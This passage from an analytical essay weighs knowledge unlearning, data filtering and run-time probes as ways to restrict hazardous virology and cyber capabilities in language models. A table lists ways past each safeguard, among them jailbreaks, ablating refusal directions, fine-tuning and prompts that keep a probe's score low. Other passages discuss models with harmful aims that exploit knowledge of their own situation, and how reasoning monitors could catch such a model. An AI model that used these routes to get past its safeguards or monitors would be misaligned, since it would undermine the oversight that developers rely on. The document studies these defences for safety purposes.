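A stronger reply to the third premise is that some harmful tasks depend on facts that reasoning alone can't supply. A model can't work out a measured property of one virus strain from general biology, just as it can't work out a stranger's phone number from knowing how telephones work. Someone has to look the fact up or do the experiment. Such facts are in $H$ but outside $\mathrm{Cl}(B)$, so a developer can remove them and keep the model's knowledge of general biology.

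It can also help the developer if a dangerous task has several parts. Li and colleagues point out that a cyberweapon needs several components, so removing knowledge of them makes the weapon less likely to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, so it completes the task with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If removing one fact lowers a single step to 10%, the probability falls to 0.07, while the model remains as good as before at the other four steps. But if the user finds the missing fact in a library and always gets that step right, the probability rises to about 0.66. The developer therefore gains most by removing facts that are also hard to find elsewhere.

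A restriction can be useful without making a task impossible, since extra cost and delay may be enough to stop an amateur. Barez and colleagues accept this to some extent, and describe unlearning as one part of a broader safety framework. But Casper and colleagues' estimate of tens of dollars suggests that the extra cost is often too small to matter.

### Roger's case for removing information

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger chooses what to remove based on how hard it would be to rediscover. Roger prioritizes biology, especially virology, because Roger considers it very hard to rediscover from scratch. Roger also suggests removing most of what a model knows about its own situation, since a model with harmful aims could exploit that knowledge.

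Known types of software vulnerability, persuasion strategies and jailbreaks are less clear cases. Roger thinks a model could probably rediscover these with enough time to think. Removing knowledge of them would still help if the developer monitors the model's written reasoning, because a model that has to invent an attack will probably write out a lot of reasoning first, while one that already knows the attack can use it at once. Roger makes an exception for models that work on defences, because they need to know about the attacks.

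Roger is mainly concerned with models that try to cause harm on their own, but much of the reasoning also applies to human misuse. The reasoning doesn't apply when the forbidden task uses only permitted knowledge. For example, if a developer wants a model to help students with hacking exercises, removing information won't stop it from helping criminals. Removal also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt or rediscovering what was removed. Roger expects models to rediscover more as they become more capable, and doesn't think removal would contain a superintelligent one.

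All of this assumes that a developer can remove information from a model's weights, which Deeb and Roger's tests put in doubt. Roger's list is therefore a guide to what would be worth removing if removal methods worked, or what is worth filtering out of the training data now.

### Facts and skills

Pathogen details are facts, many of them independent of one another, while finding software flaws is a skill that draws on general rules and improves with practice. This difference affects how well removal can work and how much harmless capability is lost with it.

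Each missing pathogen detail is a separate obstacle. Knowing nine details may not help with the tenth, and a model can't check a guess without a laboratory. A model looking for software flaws, however, can run the program and learn from its mistakes. It also needs to read code closely, reason about unexpected inputs and know how programs fail, and a good programming assistant needs these abilities too. Li and colleagues concede that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. Barez and colleagues add that a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations.

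Roger thinks the two cases are closer than this suggests, because skills depend on facts. Nobody can write Python without knowing its syntax, and current models must learn the pattern of a recursive function before they can write one. Removing that information would therefore remove the skill too. This argument is reasonable for a narrow skill with its own vocabulary, but less convincing for finding flaws, where the relevant facts are mostly about programming. Even Perl, which has its own syntax, came back quickly in Proud and Fram's tests.

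Roger also describes weakening knowledge by mixing it with false facts instead of deleting it. If 90% of the vulnerabilities a model has learned are fake, it has to test them to find the real ones, and a failed attempt may get it caught. This would be harder to use against someone who can test attacks in private, and it could also mislead honest users. The simplest version that Deeb and Roger tried did not work.

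A reader of Roger's post added that models may store arbitrary facts and learned skills in different kinds of circuits, and that researchers have had more success interpreting the circuits behind skills. If so, researchers may have the most trouble locating the knowledge most worth removing, and the skills they can locate may be too useful to delete.

There is little direct evidence on whether skills need a different method. The closest study is by Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, who compared dangerous knowledge with toxic language on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For dangerous knowledge, they used a version of RMU that changes the direction of an activation and ignores its length. When they used the same loss on toxic language, toxicity fell by only 2% to 3%. They then trained a probe for toxicity at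 each of nine layers and minimised

$$\sum_{i} \left(h_i \cdot r_i\right)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the activation at layer $i$ and $r_i$ is the toxicity direction that the probe found there. This reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%. A separate direction for each layer made sense because the directions in different layers had little in common, with most cosines below 0.5.

The study supports the general claim that the method should suit the target. But toxicity is a tendency, not a skill, and WMDP contains both facts and procedures, so the comparison doesn't show which method suits the ability to find software flaws. Deeb and Roger's test is even less informative about skills, because it works only for independent facts. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives "suppressed but recoverable skill" as the characteristic failure when the target is a secret, a behaviour or a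 capability.

For now, it seems sensible to remove or filter out specific details about pathogens, and to handle knowledge of software flaws more through access controls and run-time checks, such as Google's cyberattack probes for Gemini.

### One virology question under each restriction

Suppose someone asks what kinds of genetic change allow a weakened vaccine strain to become dangerous again. A vaccine developer needs the answer to design a strain that stays weak, but someone could also use it to make a virus more harmful. The table shows what each kind of restriction would probably do, judging by the experiments described above.

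| Restriction | Reply to an ordinary user | Reply to a vetted vaccine researcher | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | An answer or a refusal, depending largely on the wording | The same | Jailbreaks, or ablating refusal directions |
| RMU | A wrong or garbled answer | The same, unless the provider keeps an unrestricted model | Fine-tuning on a few examples |
| Clamped features | A wrong answer, possibly a confident one | A normal answer if the provider turns the clamp off | Deleting the clamp, for anyone who has the weights |
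| Data filtering | A vague or wrong answer | The same, unless the provider trains a second model | Pasting in a paper that contains the answer |
| Removable module | A vague or wrong answer | A full answer with the module on | Pasting in a paper, or stealing the module |
| Run-time probe | A refusal or a weaker model's answer if the score is high | A full answer if the provider turns the probe off | A prompt that keeps the score low |

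None of these methods can distinguish the two purposes from the question alone. If both people send exactly the same text $x$, the model computes the same activations $h(x)$, so any restriction that depends only on those activations treats them alike. However well researchers understand the model's internals, the provider can treat the two people differently only by using other information, such as the earlier conversation or what it knows about the account.

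Li and colleagues also proposed serving the unlearned model to everyday users and the original to approved ones, such as virology researchers and security professionals. A removable module achieves this with fewer resources. Anthropic concedes, however, that some dangerous capabilities may overlap too much with general knowledge for any method to separate. Roland and colleagues took the text for their virology module from a general archive of life-science papers, so turning the module off probably removes harmless virology too. People with a good reason to ask but no credentials, such as students and those in small laboratories, lose the most.

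Vetting users also has limits. A commenter on Roger's post points out that a company can almost never tell whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker. Vetting may work better for virology than for programming, because a research institute can vouch for its virologists, while millions of people have ordinary reasons to ask about security.

### Stronger models and search tools

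Two recent changes make the recombination argument stronger. Better reasoning increases what a model can work out from the knowledge it keeps, and a search tool increases the knowledge it starts with. If $S$ is everything the tool can find, the condition for selective removal becomes

$$H \not\subseteq \mathrm{Cl}(B \cup S)$$

Shumailov and colleagues count text in the prompt and evidence available for retrieval as part of a model's knowledge, so on their definition a model can regain forbidden knowledge without any change to its weights. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. When a model uses search, the results are added to its prompt automatically.

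The experiment on algorithms suggests how much a web search could restore. Given a step-by-step explanation in ordinary language, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B each recovered all 20 algorithms at least once. A web page with the same explanation would presumably work as well. Without hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered only half of the algorithms even with feedback from a stronger model, which raised its average success rate from 20.5% to 36.6%. At least for small models, getting the missing idea helped more than getting feedback on their own attempts.

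Li and colleagues say that the WMDP questions about building a biological agent mostly cover knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily get from routine online sources. Removing such facts from a model with web access would achieve little on its own. Removal still makes sense for facts that aren't online, and for models without a search tool.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the weights unchanged but prevented four models from writing the name of the algorithm they needed. Success rates fell by 23.2 percentage points on average, which suggests that the names helped the models retrieve the methods from memory. Using a search engine also depends on knowing the right words, so a model that has lost a subject's vocabulary may search less effectively. Nobody has tested this on hazardous knowledge, and a user who knows the vocabulary could supply it.

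The provider of a hosted model usually runs the search tool as well, so the provider can block some results, record suspicious queries and check the model's activations after it reads a page. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that such filtering is necessary even after perfect unlearning, though they expect it to be imperfect because whether a request is harmful often depends on context. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool without these checks.

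Better reasoning will probably make knowledge removal less effective in software before it does in biology. Zhao and colleagues note that systems such as AlphaEvolve have already found algorithms that outperform the best human designs on selected tasks. A computer can test a new program in seconds, while a missing measurement in virology may still require a laboratory. But a strong model might learn to predict some measurements from related data. Developers will therefore have to repeat their tests for removed knowledge with each new model and whenever they give a model a new tool.
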